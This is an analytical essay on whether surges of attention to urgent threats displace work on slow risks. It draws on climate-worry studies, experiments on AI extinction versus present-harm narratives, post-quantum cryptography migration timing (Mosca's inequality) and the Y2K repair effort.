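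One explanation is that a frightened person sees other things as more dangerous too, which psychologists call affect generalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed total of worry, although a general rise in anxiety could hide some smaller trade-off. Weber had earlier blamed the 2008 recession for displacing concern about climate change, as had Lorraine Whitmarsh, who co-wrote the UK survey. Their later results are more convincing because they went against this view.

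Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, reached the opposite conclusion from nearly 19 million tweets in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022). The number of tweets that mentioned climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had gained users, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). The daily number fell by 3,308 for every thousand new COVID-19 deaths, about 15 percent of the 2019 daily average, according to Dunaief's *D. None of the Above*, a newspaper interview with Smirnov. The remaining tweets also contained less fear and anger when COVID-19 was worse, even after Smirnov and Hsieh allowed for media coverage, natural disasters and political events. They took this as a sign that worry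 about climate change had itself shrunk.

A later analysis, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covers nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022 and reports the same decline in expressions of fear and anxiety. The link with COVID-19 was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

The surveys measure worry better than the tweets do. If the most anxious people switched to tweeting about COVID-19, the average climate tweet would become calmer even if nobody had become less worried. The surveys asked the same people directly each time. But a respondent can repeat a settled opinion without feeling much, and Evensen and colleagues suggested that future studies measure emotion more directly. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed and mentions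 work in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

The fall in attention is much less disputed. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) covers all the links that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate stories fell by 80 percent in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during that autumn's record wildfires and then fell again.

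Whether an older issue loses attention also depends on how closely it is related to the new one. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media?*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) followed 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel broke out on 28 February 2026. Attention to Israel and Palestine rose along with attention to the new conflict. Of the users who had focused on the war in Ukraine more than on the other conflicts studied, nearly half switched their main focus to Iran. Other politics and non-political subjects lost their share of users' reposts more consistently. Some of this had reversed by the summer. Part of the attention also came from people who had previously reposted little about any conflict, so the pool of attention was not entirely fixed.

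### Concern without priority

People can stay worried about a problem and still want the government to deal with something else first. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (Yoon and Yang, 2026) compares American polls from 2007 to 2024. Roughly 60 percent of respondents worried about global warming, but only about 35 percent called climate change a top national priority, compared with about 75 percent for the economy. In years when the economy gained priority, climate change tended to lose it (the yearly changes had a correlation of −0.77). This correlation is based on at most 17 yearly changes, and events such as a change of president could affect both answers. Still, the pattern is consistent with the economy displacing climate change as a priority while worry about global warming held fairly steady.

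Yoon and Yang explain the gap with a model in which people learn about a problem partly from experience and partly from each other. In each group of people, the share who are concerned moves towards

C* = (1 − s) × I + s × f(X)

Here I is the problem's true severity, from 0 to 1, and s is the weight people put on what others think. X is the share of the people around them who are concerned, and f is an S-shaped curve under which a large majority counts as nearly everyone and a small minority as nearly no one.

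Suppose two problems both have severity 0.8. If people judge the first entirely from experience, as they roughly do with prices and wages, 80 percent are concerned. If the weight they give to others' views (s) is 0.8 for the second, and the country is split into two equal political camps that ignore each other, nearly everyone in one camp may be concerned (0.16 + 0.8, or 96 percent) and hardly anyone in the other (about 16 percent). On average, 56 percent are then concerned about the second problem, which is a majority but still fewer than for the first.

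In the model, people also respond late to a problem that gets worse gradually. Everyone starts out unconcerned, and their unconcerned neighbours keep them that way well after the problem has become the more serious of the two. The delay grows with s. This could explain why slow-moving risks get attention late, but Yoon and Yang assume that the two problems compete, so their model cannot show whether they do. When both problems are mild, social learning instead gives too much priority to the one that people learn about from each other.

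### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The dispute about AI began with criticism of people who worry about its most extreme risks. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The next month *Nature* ran an editorial with the message "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, describes critics who want to set aside the extreme risks in favour of immediate ones, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs, misinformation and faked pornography.

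Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people, whom they recruited through Prolific, a service that supplies paid participants for research:

- Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States.
- Study 2, on 21 May 2024, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.
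- Study 3, on 13 June 2024, had 4,800 in the United States.

In each study, one group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone.

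Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Study 1 asked how likely AI was to cause each problem or to be capable of causing it ("capability"). Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question combined likelihood with impact, so Study 2 asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. Study 3 asked all three questions.

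The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, researchers treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
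| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, they would reduce concern about those harms. Six of the seven effects are increases, though only one of those is significant after adjustment. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just misses significance. Study 3 did not find this fall, and its uncertainty range for the same question runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall among Americans is probably small. But half of Study 2's participants were British, and nobody repeated the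 experiment in Britain.

Participants also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equal for impact. Reading about extinction did not change that order.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. Participants read five headlines once, which is a weak imitation of months of news coverage. They could also give every risk a high score, because they did not have to choose between risks. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

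#### The opposite direction

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of a future danger distracts people from present harms. People who worry about slow-moving risks usually fear the reverse, that an urgent threat will distract people from a distant or gradual one. An effect that is absent in one direction may exist in the other. The article discusses only the effects of the extinction headlines, but one group read only about present harms and the participants also rated existential risks. The data are public, so someone could use them to test for the reverse effect.

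The result is more relevant to slow-moving risks if a risk's drama matters more than its timing. Extinction is distant but dramatic, whereas biased decisions do gradual damage and rarely produce a focusing event. In the experiment, the dramatic threat did not make people care less about the gradual harm. This gives some reason to doubt that a dramatic AI story by itself makes people dismiss slower AI risks. It is weaker evidence about the effect of threats from outside AI, or about problems that people see as unrelated.

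### Which messages move people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did make people choose between messages about AI. They wanted to know which messages would get Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 adults 15 questions each. For each question, respondents saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 (three on each of six themes) and chose the most and least compelling.

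Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, and only fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The messages about children did well whatever their wording, but one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

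Forced choices of this kind show which theme wins, but a higher score for one theme automatically lowers another's, so the scores cannot show that hearing about jobs makes anyone less worried about extinction. They also don't measure what people go on to do. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and they rarely connected the issue to politics.

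The team work for campaigning and policy organisations that want stricter rules on AI, and some of them worry about extinction. They plan to win public support by pointing to concrete harms, then use it to pass laws that also reduce the extreme risks. They note that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news coverage in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots. The plan depends on worries about different AI risks reinforcing each other. It also depends on the laws being broad enough, because a law that protects children from chatbots may do nothing about a system that its developers cannot control.

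### Do worries about AI compete?

The argument that the two worries are complements starts from the experiments. Someone who learns of a new way AI could be dangerous has little reason to think its other effects are safer, and may well trust its makers less. Many remedies also serve both camps, such as independent testing, incident reporting and legal liability for developers. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought that neither individuals nor the coalitions that influence policy had been distracted. He also thought that the two camps had often benefited from each other since 2023, though they were mostly unwilling to work together.

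The reply is that the critics were mostly complaining about where money and attention go, not about private opinion. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in October 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first would shift money and legislators' attention. News coverage, meetings and grants could shift even if opinion did not change.

The policy record from that autumn is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern about extinction had taken over the agenda. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and one dealt with harm to society. The British government explained that other international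 bodies were already working on present harms. That may be right, but a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so the three on other risks left fewer for present harms.

### From individual worry to organisations

An organisation can neglect a risk even when everyone in it remains as worried about it as before. In 2004, the FBI's head of criminal investigations was publicly warning about mortgage fraud while his division was losing investigators to other work. A chief information security officer may be sure that quantum computers will one day break today's encryption and still spend this year's money on defending against AI-assisted attacks, because those could cause a breach before the next board meeting.

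The surveys and experiments therefore test only whether displacement happens because people stop believing that the slow risk matters. Their results make this look unlikely for climate change and for present harms from AI. A manager or campaigner who wants to restore money to work on slow risks after a surge probably does not have to persuade people again that the problem is real.

The findings about attention are closer to how organisations work, since meetings and reading time are also limited. Even so, an 80 percent fall in shared links does not imply a fall of any particular size in spending, because reposting a link takes almost no effort, while budgets are tied to contracts and staff. The participants were members of the public, too. Grant-makers and security chiefs, who are supposed to compare risks as part of their job, might be less easily distracted, though the news and their own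 boards also push them towards the latest threat.

Weber's work with farmers suggests that concern can also fail to produce enough action because people who worry about a risk tend to take one step against it and then stop, which she called the single action bias. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) or to have crop insurance (−0.47), though some may have needed less insurance because they had storage. A board that pays for a list of where it still uses old encryption might similarly feel that it has dealt with the problem, when the list is only the start of several years' work.

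## When putting off a slow risk is a mistake

A board might pay for a list of its old encryption, then spend the rest of the year's money on stopping ransomware. It may be neglecting the slower risk or spending wisely, depending on how much good the money would have done against each risk and how much harm the delay will cause.

### Equal returns at the margin

Economists judge how a budget is divided by comparing how much good one more dollar would do in each place. If it would do more good spent on a slow risk than on a fast threat, the organisation should move money to the slow risk until the next dollar would do equal good on either. How serious a risk is matters less than how much difference more money would make to it.

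A real surge in a fast threat therefore justifies moving some money to it. Suppose an organisation has $12 million to split between a fast threat and a slow risk, and the good the next dollar does on each is proportional to the stakes divided by current spending. If the stakes are equal, it should spend $6 million on each. If the stakes of the fast threat then double, it should spend $8 million there and $4 million on the slow risk, so cutting the slow work by a third is justified. But if managers panic and cut the slow work by another $2 million, to $2 million, that further cut is neglect, because the next dollar would then do two and a half times as much good on the slow risk as on the fast threat.

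The formula in this example follows Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report on existential risk, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Cotton-Barratt argued that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of resources adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending. This matters in a surge because many other people move money at the same time. If the stakes of a threat double and total spending on it rises fivefold, the next dollar does 60 percent less good than before the news broke.

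Security buyers tend to rank ordinary weaknesses by expected yearly loss and quantum risks by a separate score, so they rarely have a common unit for comparing the two. In *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, Shaw (2026) measured both in dollars lost per year of delay. For ordinary attacks, this is the yearly chance of a theft times the value of the data. For quantum attacks, it is the value of the new data the organisation sends each year, times the share an adversary can record, times the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken it.

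One of Shaw's examples is MOSIP, public software for national identity systems. Delay in protecting the records that its enrolment centres send in costs an estimated $10,000 a year from ordinary attacks and about $800,000 a year from quantum attacks, mainly because the records have to stay secret for fifty years. Adding the quantum cost moved these records from sixth to first on the list of data to protect. But Shaw's inputs were assumptions based on public documents. In the other three systems tested, adding the quantum cost changed the order less than a disagreement between two analysts might.

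The order should also depend on how long each job takes. A rule from factory scheduling is to start with the job that has the highest cost of delay per unit of working time. Suppose a patch takes a week and prevents losses of $100,000 a year, while protecting the identity records takes a year. Doing the patch first delays the records by a week, which costs about $15,000, while doing the records first delays the patch by a year, which costs $100,000. The patch should therefore come first, although the risk it removes is only an eighth as large.

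If there is always another patch, each interruption can be right by this rule and the year-long job still never gets done. In that case the order of work is fine but the team is too small, and the organisation should compare the $800,000 a year with the cost of hiring a second team. In Shaw's simulated backlogs, finishing all of one kind of work before starting the other cost 27 to 150 percent more than the best order, while a single list ranked by cost of delay came within 10 percent of the best.

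### Mosca's inequality

The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts replacing cryptography, which is slow, with fixing a software bug, which staff can do soon after finding it. The mathematician Michele Mosca asked in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (2015) whether the world would be ready in time, and he supplied the rule that most planners now use to decide when to start the replacement.

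Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. An organisation that starts today goes on sending data under the old encryption until year y. The last of that data has to stay secret until year x + y. An adversary who recorded it can read it from year z. So some data will become readable too early if

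x + y > z

The gap is also the amount of data at risk, measured in years. Data sent in year t has to stay secret until year t + x, so it is at risk if t is later than z − x. The old encryption stays in use until year y, so everything sent between year z − x and year y is at risk, which is x + y − z years' worth of data.

A hypothetical organisation has records that must stay secret for ten years. Migrating to quantum-safe encryption would take it six years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is twelve years away. If it starts migrating now, the four years of data it sends between year 2 and year 6 are at risk. If it starts two years late, it finishes in year 8, and six years of data are at risk. To avoid any exposure, it would have had to start four years ago.

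Real migrations are more gradual than this. An organisation moves its systems one at a time, so it can protect the most sensitive ones in the first two years and lose much less than the formula implies. That is a good reason to work out x and y for each system separately.

Digital signatures often need no lasting secrecy. When a browser checks a website's signature, an attacker who can forge it ten years later gains nothing from that old visit. Here x is 0, so the sum is 0 + 6 and the start can wait six years. The same organisation, facing the same quantum computer, is four years late with its other job. On these figures, it could borrow the signature team for a year to deal with a wave of attacks without neglecting the signature work.

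Some signatures do have a long life, however. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum*, note that the keys that devices use to check their software updates can last a decade or more. (All of them have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products, but the point doesn't depend on that.) If a factory machine runs for fifteen years and nobody can change its key, a forger could take over the machine at any time after the quantum computer arrives. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026) accordingly has a separate calculation for signatures that replaces x with the lifetime of the device or key.

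| Case | x | y | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year records, start now | 10 | 6 | 12 | 4 years of data at risk |
| Ten-year records, start two years late | 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 years of data at risk |
| Ten-year records, slower migration | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 years of data at risk |
| Short-lived signatures | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 years to spare |
| Fixed keys in fifteen-year machines | 15 | 6 | 12 | 9 years of machines at risk |

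### When nobody knows z

The estimate that the quantum computer is twelve years away is uncertain. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, whose answers put the chance of its arrival at 28 to 49 percent within ten years and 51 to 70 percent within fifteen. The low end of each range comes from a cautious reading of the answers, and the high end from a bold reading.

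Let F(t) be the chance that the machine exists by year t. An organisation that delays one more year sends another year of data under the old encryption, and that data has to stay secret until about year x + y. If an adversary is recording the data, the chance of losing its secrecy is about F(x + y). This replaces the yes-or-no answer of Mosca's inequality with a probability of loss for each year of delay.

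Shaw fitted two curves to the experts' answers, one for each end of the ranges. On those curves, each year's delay in protecting the ten-year records has a 55 to 73 percent chance of exposing that year's data. If the organisation starts on the signatures now, the chance that the machine arrives before it finishes is 12 to 28 percent. If it waits six years, as the fixed date seemed to allow, the chance is 37 to 58 percent. It can still put the signatures after the records, but waiting the six years would add to the risk.

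Gupta et al. simulated the same case, with x at 10 and y at 6, using a spread of expert forecasts. Starting in 2030 instead of 2026 raised the expected share of the secrecy period in which the data is exposed from 37 to 54 percent. Delay considerably increases exposure, but the risk is large even for an organisation that starts at once, and starting late still gives some protection.

Forecasts of when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive may be too early. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) compares surveys, which centre on about 2038 to 2040, with an estimate based on the physics and the pace of hardware, which centres on about 2052. It puts the combined chance of such a machine by 2035 at between one in twelve and one in four. At those odds delay does less harm, especially for data that only needs to stay secret for a short time. The date hardly matters for secrets that must last thirty to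 fifty years, since the machine is very likely to arrive within that time on either estimate.

A single deadline for everything is therefore crude, although regulators need one, and the US standards agency has proposed 2035 as the cut-off for the old methods. On Shaw's curves, data that an adversary records in 2035 has a 46 to 66 percent chance of becoming readable too early if it must stay secret for five years, and about a 99 percent chance if it must stay secret for thirty. *GAUGE* (2026) treats the choice of start date as an optimal stopping problem, in which the organisation waits to act until the rising chance of the machine's arrival passes a threshold. If the time until the machine arrives is known for certain, this reduces to Mosca's inequality.

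### What waiting can gain

Waiting is often sensible. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it needs a $10 million programme, and it will know in a year. Starting now costs $10 million. If the company waits, there is a 50 percent chance that it spends nothing and a 50 percent chance that it spends $10 million plus the cost of being a year late. If lateness costs $4 million, waiting has an expected cost of $7 million and is the better choice. If lateness costs $12 million, waiting has an expected cost of $11 million and the company should start now.

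More generally, if p is the chance that the programme is needed, C is its cost and L is the cost of lateness, waiting pays when

(1 − p) × C > p × L

When p is 90 percent, a lateness cost of just over $1.1 million is enough to make starting now cheaper.

The case for waiting a year assumes that the year brings an answer. A climate exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) shows this with a planner who can cut emissions now or first learn more about how strongly the planet warms. The saving from waiting is proportional to how much of the uncertainty the new information removes, so waiting saves nothing if the planner learns nothing. Once the planner also faces a large enough penalty for irreversible damage, acting now costs less than waiting.

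Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the term "quasi-option value" in 1974 for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) traces its later use. Arrow and Fisher were considering development that might permanently damage the environment, where waiting keeps the options open. Whether the idea favours delay depends on which step is irreversible. With "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, waiting can't be undone, because nobody can take back data that an adversary has already copied.

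Waiting can also bring better tools. If a year's wait produced software that cut the migration from six years to four, the organisation would finish in year five instead of year six. Such a speedup is plausible for some of the work, since AI can already search code for old cryptography, but less plausible for equipment that someone has to replace by hand.

Discounting slightly strengthens the case for delay. At 4 percent a year, a loss twelve years away counts for about 62 percent of the same loss today, and spending $10 million six years from now costs about $7.9 million in today's money. These savings are too small to outweigh a large and probable loss.

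Finally, the risk may fade, or someone else may deal with it. Engineers may never build a large enough quantum computer, and a small firm's suppliers may do most of the migration for it. Shaw adds that an ordinary thief may get the data first. If the chance of theft is steady at about 20 percent a year, only about 7 percent of the data would still be secret after twelve years, leaving little for a quantum computer to reveal. An organisation in that position should fix its ordinary security first.

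### What waiting can cost

The strongest argument against waiting is that spending more later can't always make up for lost time. Campbell (2025), in *Enterprise Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, estimated that even under optimistic assumptions small firms would need five to seven years to migrate, medium ones eight to twelve, and large ones twelve to fifteen or more. Part of the reason is that systems depend on each other. *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration* (2024) describes clusters of systems that an organisation has to migrate together, in a fixed order, because a server that supports only the new method can't work with a client that supports only the old one. Hiring more engineers doesn't let an organisation finish a later step before the one it depends on.

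The same reasoning applies outside cryptography. A society can safely wait for signs of a gradual harm only if they appear early enough to leave time for a remedy. People who argue that gradual AI risks can be met as they appear are assuming that y, the time a remedy takes, is short.

Specialists are scarce as well. An organisation that takes its few cryptographers off the migration may not get them back, as some prosecutors feared with the FBI's fraud investigators. Organisations that all wait for the same news will also compete for the same people when it comes, so the late starters will probably pay more and wait longer.

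Finally, delay can cause data exposure that no one can reverse. Large-scale interception leaves no forensic trace, according to *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026), so an organisation losing data this way gets no signal that it should stop waiting. This weakens the usual argument for delay, that managers can always speed up if things get worse.

### Ord on the timing of work

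The philosopher Toby Ord set out a similar balance in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called the main reason for delay nearsightedness, because people see distant threats badly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may later discover that another risk was more serious, that they picked the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

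Against this Ord set four reasons to work early:

- Course setting. If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more wasted work.
- Self-improvement. Someone who gains a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- Growth. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth. Some research has stages that have to happen one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

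Ord was least certain about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Cryptographic migration is a stronger example. These reasons suggest that a narrow project based on guesses about a distant danger can often stop for a year during a surge without much loss, while interrupting training, recruitment or long sequences of dependent steps does more damage. Those longer efforts are still tempting to cut because they have the least to show in any one year.

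Cotton-Barratt's report was partly a reply to Ord, and it contains the best argument for moving people towards fast threats. Many people will have time to work on a danger that comes late, but only those working now can reduce one that comes soon. Cotton-Barratt compared the value of extra safety work for AI that arrived within twenty years with work for AI that arrived in the fifty years after that, multiplying three ratios. The middle estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were:

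- 0.22 for how likely the early arrival was compared with the late one;
- 1.5 for how well people could already see what work would be useful;
- 10 for how much more work the late problem would eventually receive.

The product is 3.3, so work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as work on the late one. In a second model, where work today also attracts more work later, work on the late problem came out about one and a half times as valuable. The individual guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest answers gives about 0.1 and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

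The result depends mostly on the factor of 10, which assumes that people will later give the slow problem far more attention than it gets now. If a series of surges draws those people to each new emergency instead, the slow problem may get no more work than the fast one. The ratio is then 1, the product falls to 0.33, and work on the slow problem is worth three times as much as work on the fast one. Anyone who leaves slow work for later should have some reason to believe that people will do it then.

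By 2026 Ord was worried about the opposite of the error he had described in 2014. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) argued that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that planners should take a wide range of dates seriously. His middle estimate was 2038, with an 80 percent range of three to 100 years away. He thought the uncertainty was unlikely to clear until the change was already happening, which removes the main benefit of waiting for information.

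Ord wanted governments to prepare more for an early arrival of transformative AI, but he suspected that people already working on AI risk were undervaluing projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. If the chance is 60 percent, as some people in the field now think, the book keeps only 40 percent, and a long project has to be two and a half times as good as a quick one to be worth starting. Ord also noted that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today.

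### Three tests for neglect

A surge has led people to neglect a slow risk if all three of these are true:

- Work on the slow risk fell below its earlier trend.
- No new information had lowered the value of that work.
- The cost of finishing late is greater than what the moved people and money achieved.

The trend matters because a budget can grow and still fall behind it, as when growth drops from 20 percent a year to 2 percent. Hours worked are a better measure than planned posts, as the FBI's borrowed agents showed. Work on a slow risk that never had any staff has no trend to fall below. It may still deserve more money, but the surge didn't cause its lack of funding.

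New information can be a good reason to cut work on a slow risk. If physicists found an obstacle that made large quantum computers much less likely, moving cryptographers to other work would be sensible, whatever was in the news that month. But recent information has mostly made the quantum threat look nearer. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) put the chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years at 19 to 34 percent, and their next survey gave a much higher range. In a 2026 summary, the analyst David Shaw (not the Shaw of the cost-of-delay method) argued that new designs would put elliptic-curve keys, which protect much web and company traffic, at risk much earlier than the RSA keys that planners usually watch. An increase in the fast threat belongs in the comparison of costs, because it is not information about the slow risk.

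The hardest part is comparing the loss from delay with the damage the engineers prevent elsewhere. Suppose a company takes its engineers off the migration of the ten-year records for a year to work on stopping other attacks, and that losing one year's data would cost it $4 million. On Shaw's two curves, the expected loss from the delay is $2.2 million to $2.9 million before discounting, if an adversary is recording everything. The company made the right choice if the engineers stopped attacks that would have cost $5 million, but not if they prevented $1 million of damage. It may also have been right to move some of the engineers but not all of them, since the first three may have stopped most of the attacks while the next seven achieved very little.

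Managers should be judged on what they could have known at the time. Defending against attacks that never came may have been the right choice, and a company that ignored its old encryption without being attacked may have been lucky. The FBI's cut clearly took its financial-crime work below trend, and its own 2004 warning about mortgage fraud suggests that the work was becoming more valuable. But judging the cut overall would require a reliable estimate of the attacks that the transferred agents prevented, and nobody has one.

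## The Year 2000 problem: a slow risk with a fixed date

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because programmers had written years as two digits, so many systems could not tell 2000 from 1900. The repairs took years and had a deadline known in advance. Because the work is finished, we can see when people did it, what it cost and what happened afterwards.

### How two digits went wrong

One early failure happened at the Pentagon in 1980, according to GAO. A system that decided who could receive military medical benefits was about to remove everyone aged 45 or younger. GAO did not set out the arithmetic, but the age suggests it. Suppose the benefits ended at 65. Someone aged 45 in 1980 would turn 65 in 2000, which the system stored as 00. The number of years left should have been

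2000 − 1980 = 20

but the program calculated

00 − 80 = −80

and treated the benefits as eighty years out of date. For someone aged 46 the sum was 99 − 80 = 19, which was right.

*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old woman who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992 because her birth year was stored as "88", and 92 − 88 = 4. Martyn Thomas ran the Y2K services of a large consulting firm, so he knew the work well but also had a stake in it. He also lists related faults. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Some personal computers would reset their clocks to 1980. Other programs would miss 29 February 2000 because their programmers knew that century years are usually not leap years but had forgotten that every fourth one is.

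Storing years as two digits was sensible at first, because memory was very expensive. Dates may have taken up 3 percent of all computer data, and dropping the century saved about 1 percent, according to Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k*.

### Why the repair took years

Correcting a single date was easy. A programmer could widen the year to four digits, or keep two and add a rule, such as reading 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and everything else as the 1900s. Finding the dates was hard. Many government systems were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and written in obsolete programming languages, and some had millions of lines of code. In January 1985, Kendall (1985) pointed out in an online discussion, *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, that many working programs no longer had source code, the text that a programmer edits.

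Most checks found no fault. Thomas cites the food company Kraft, which tested 832 of the small computers that control factory machinery. About 83 used dates, and about three of those had a fault. Kraft had to test them all because it could not know in advance which were faulty, and a faulty one could leave food undercooked.

Repairs also had to match across systems. If one computer read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and another read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, the first would read "40" as 1940 and the second as 2040. Each could pass its own tests and still corrupt the other's records when they exchanged data. US federal agencies had 284 data links with state governments alone.

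The next step was testing. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. GAO wanted federal agencies to finish their conversions by early 1999 to leave a year for testing and corrections. The New York Stock Exchange, which started early, needed seven years and $30 million.

### Forty years of warnings

A fix was available by the late 1950s, when Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer who helped create the business language COBOL, added a feature that allowed four-digit years. Few programmers used it. Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979, met with derision and retired in 1982, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. Time also reports that in 1977 a young Canadian computer operator, Peter de Jager, told his manager that the bank system they ran would fail in 2000, and the manager laughed. De Jager published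 the article "Doomsday 2000" in September 1993. Its opening, reproduced by the German research group RVS, compares computer professionals to a driver who can see a crash coming and cannot stop.

Ignoring Bemer in 1971 was defensible. Storage was expensive, most programs of the time would be scrapped before 2000, and software companies would later sell tools that found and fixed many of the faults automatically. The previous section described these gains from waiting. These reasons were weaker by the 1990s, when storage was cheap and the date was close, yet the industry was still making new faulty products. Thomas notes that Windows 95 had Y2K faults. Some personal computers from 1994 and 1995 had start-up software that could not accept any date after 1999.

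Most of the people who knew about the problem did not control the money. A British survey of 535 organisations in May 1995 found that 70 percent of computer managers were fully aware of it, compared with 15 percent of senior managers. Only 8 percent of the organisations had checked all their systems. In the United States, Congress held its first hearing on the problem in April 1996, and a House committee found that only 9 of 24 large federal departments and agencies had a plan.

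### The rush

GAO put Y2K on its list of high-risk federal problems in February 1997. That month the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) estimated that federal repairs would cost $2.3 billion. Nextgov's *OMB will issue Year 2000 cost updates* (1997) reported that industry and government executives immediately doubted the figure, and they were right. That summer the Treasury tripled its estimate from $369 million to $1.1 billion, mostly because of the Internal Revenue Service's systems.

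The later figures come from OMB's quarterly reports, including the last one before the deadline, the *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). *Most Y2K Fixes Not Done* (Government Executive, 1998), *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (Route Fifty, 1998) and *OMB says Y2K cost estimate now tops $8 billion* (Saldarini, 1999) covered the earlier reports as they came out.

| Date | Estimated federal cost | State of the work |
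|---|---|---|
| February 1997 | $2.3 billion | 21 percent of critical systems ready (in May) |
| February 1998 | $4.7 billion | 60 percent of critical systems still to fix or replace |
| December 1998 | $6.4 billion | tests unfinished on nearly 40 percent of systems |
| June 1999 | $8.05 billion | grade of B− from a House subcommittee |
| December 1999 | $8.38 billion | 99.9 percent of critical systems ready |

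Of the $8.38 billion, agencies spent $65 million in fiscal 1996, $815 million in 1997, $2.6 billion in 1998 and $4.1 billion in 1999. They spent four-fifths of the total in 1998 and 1999.

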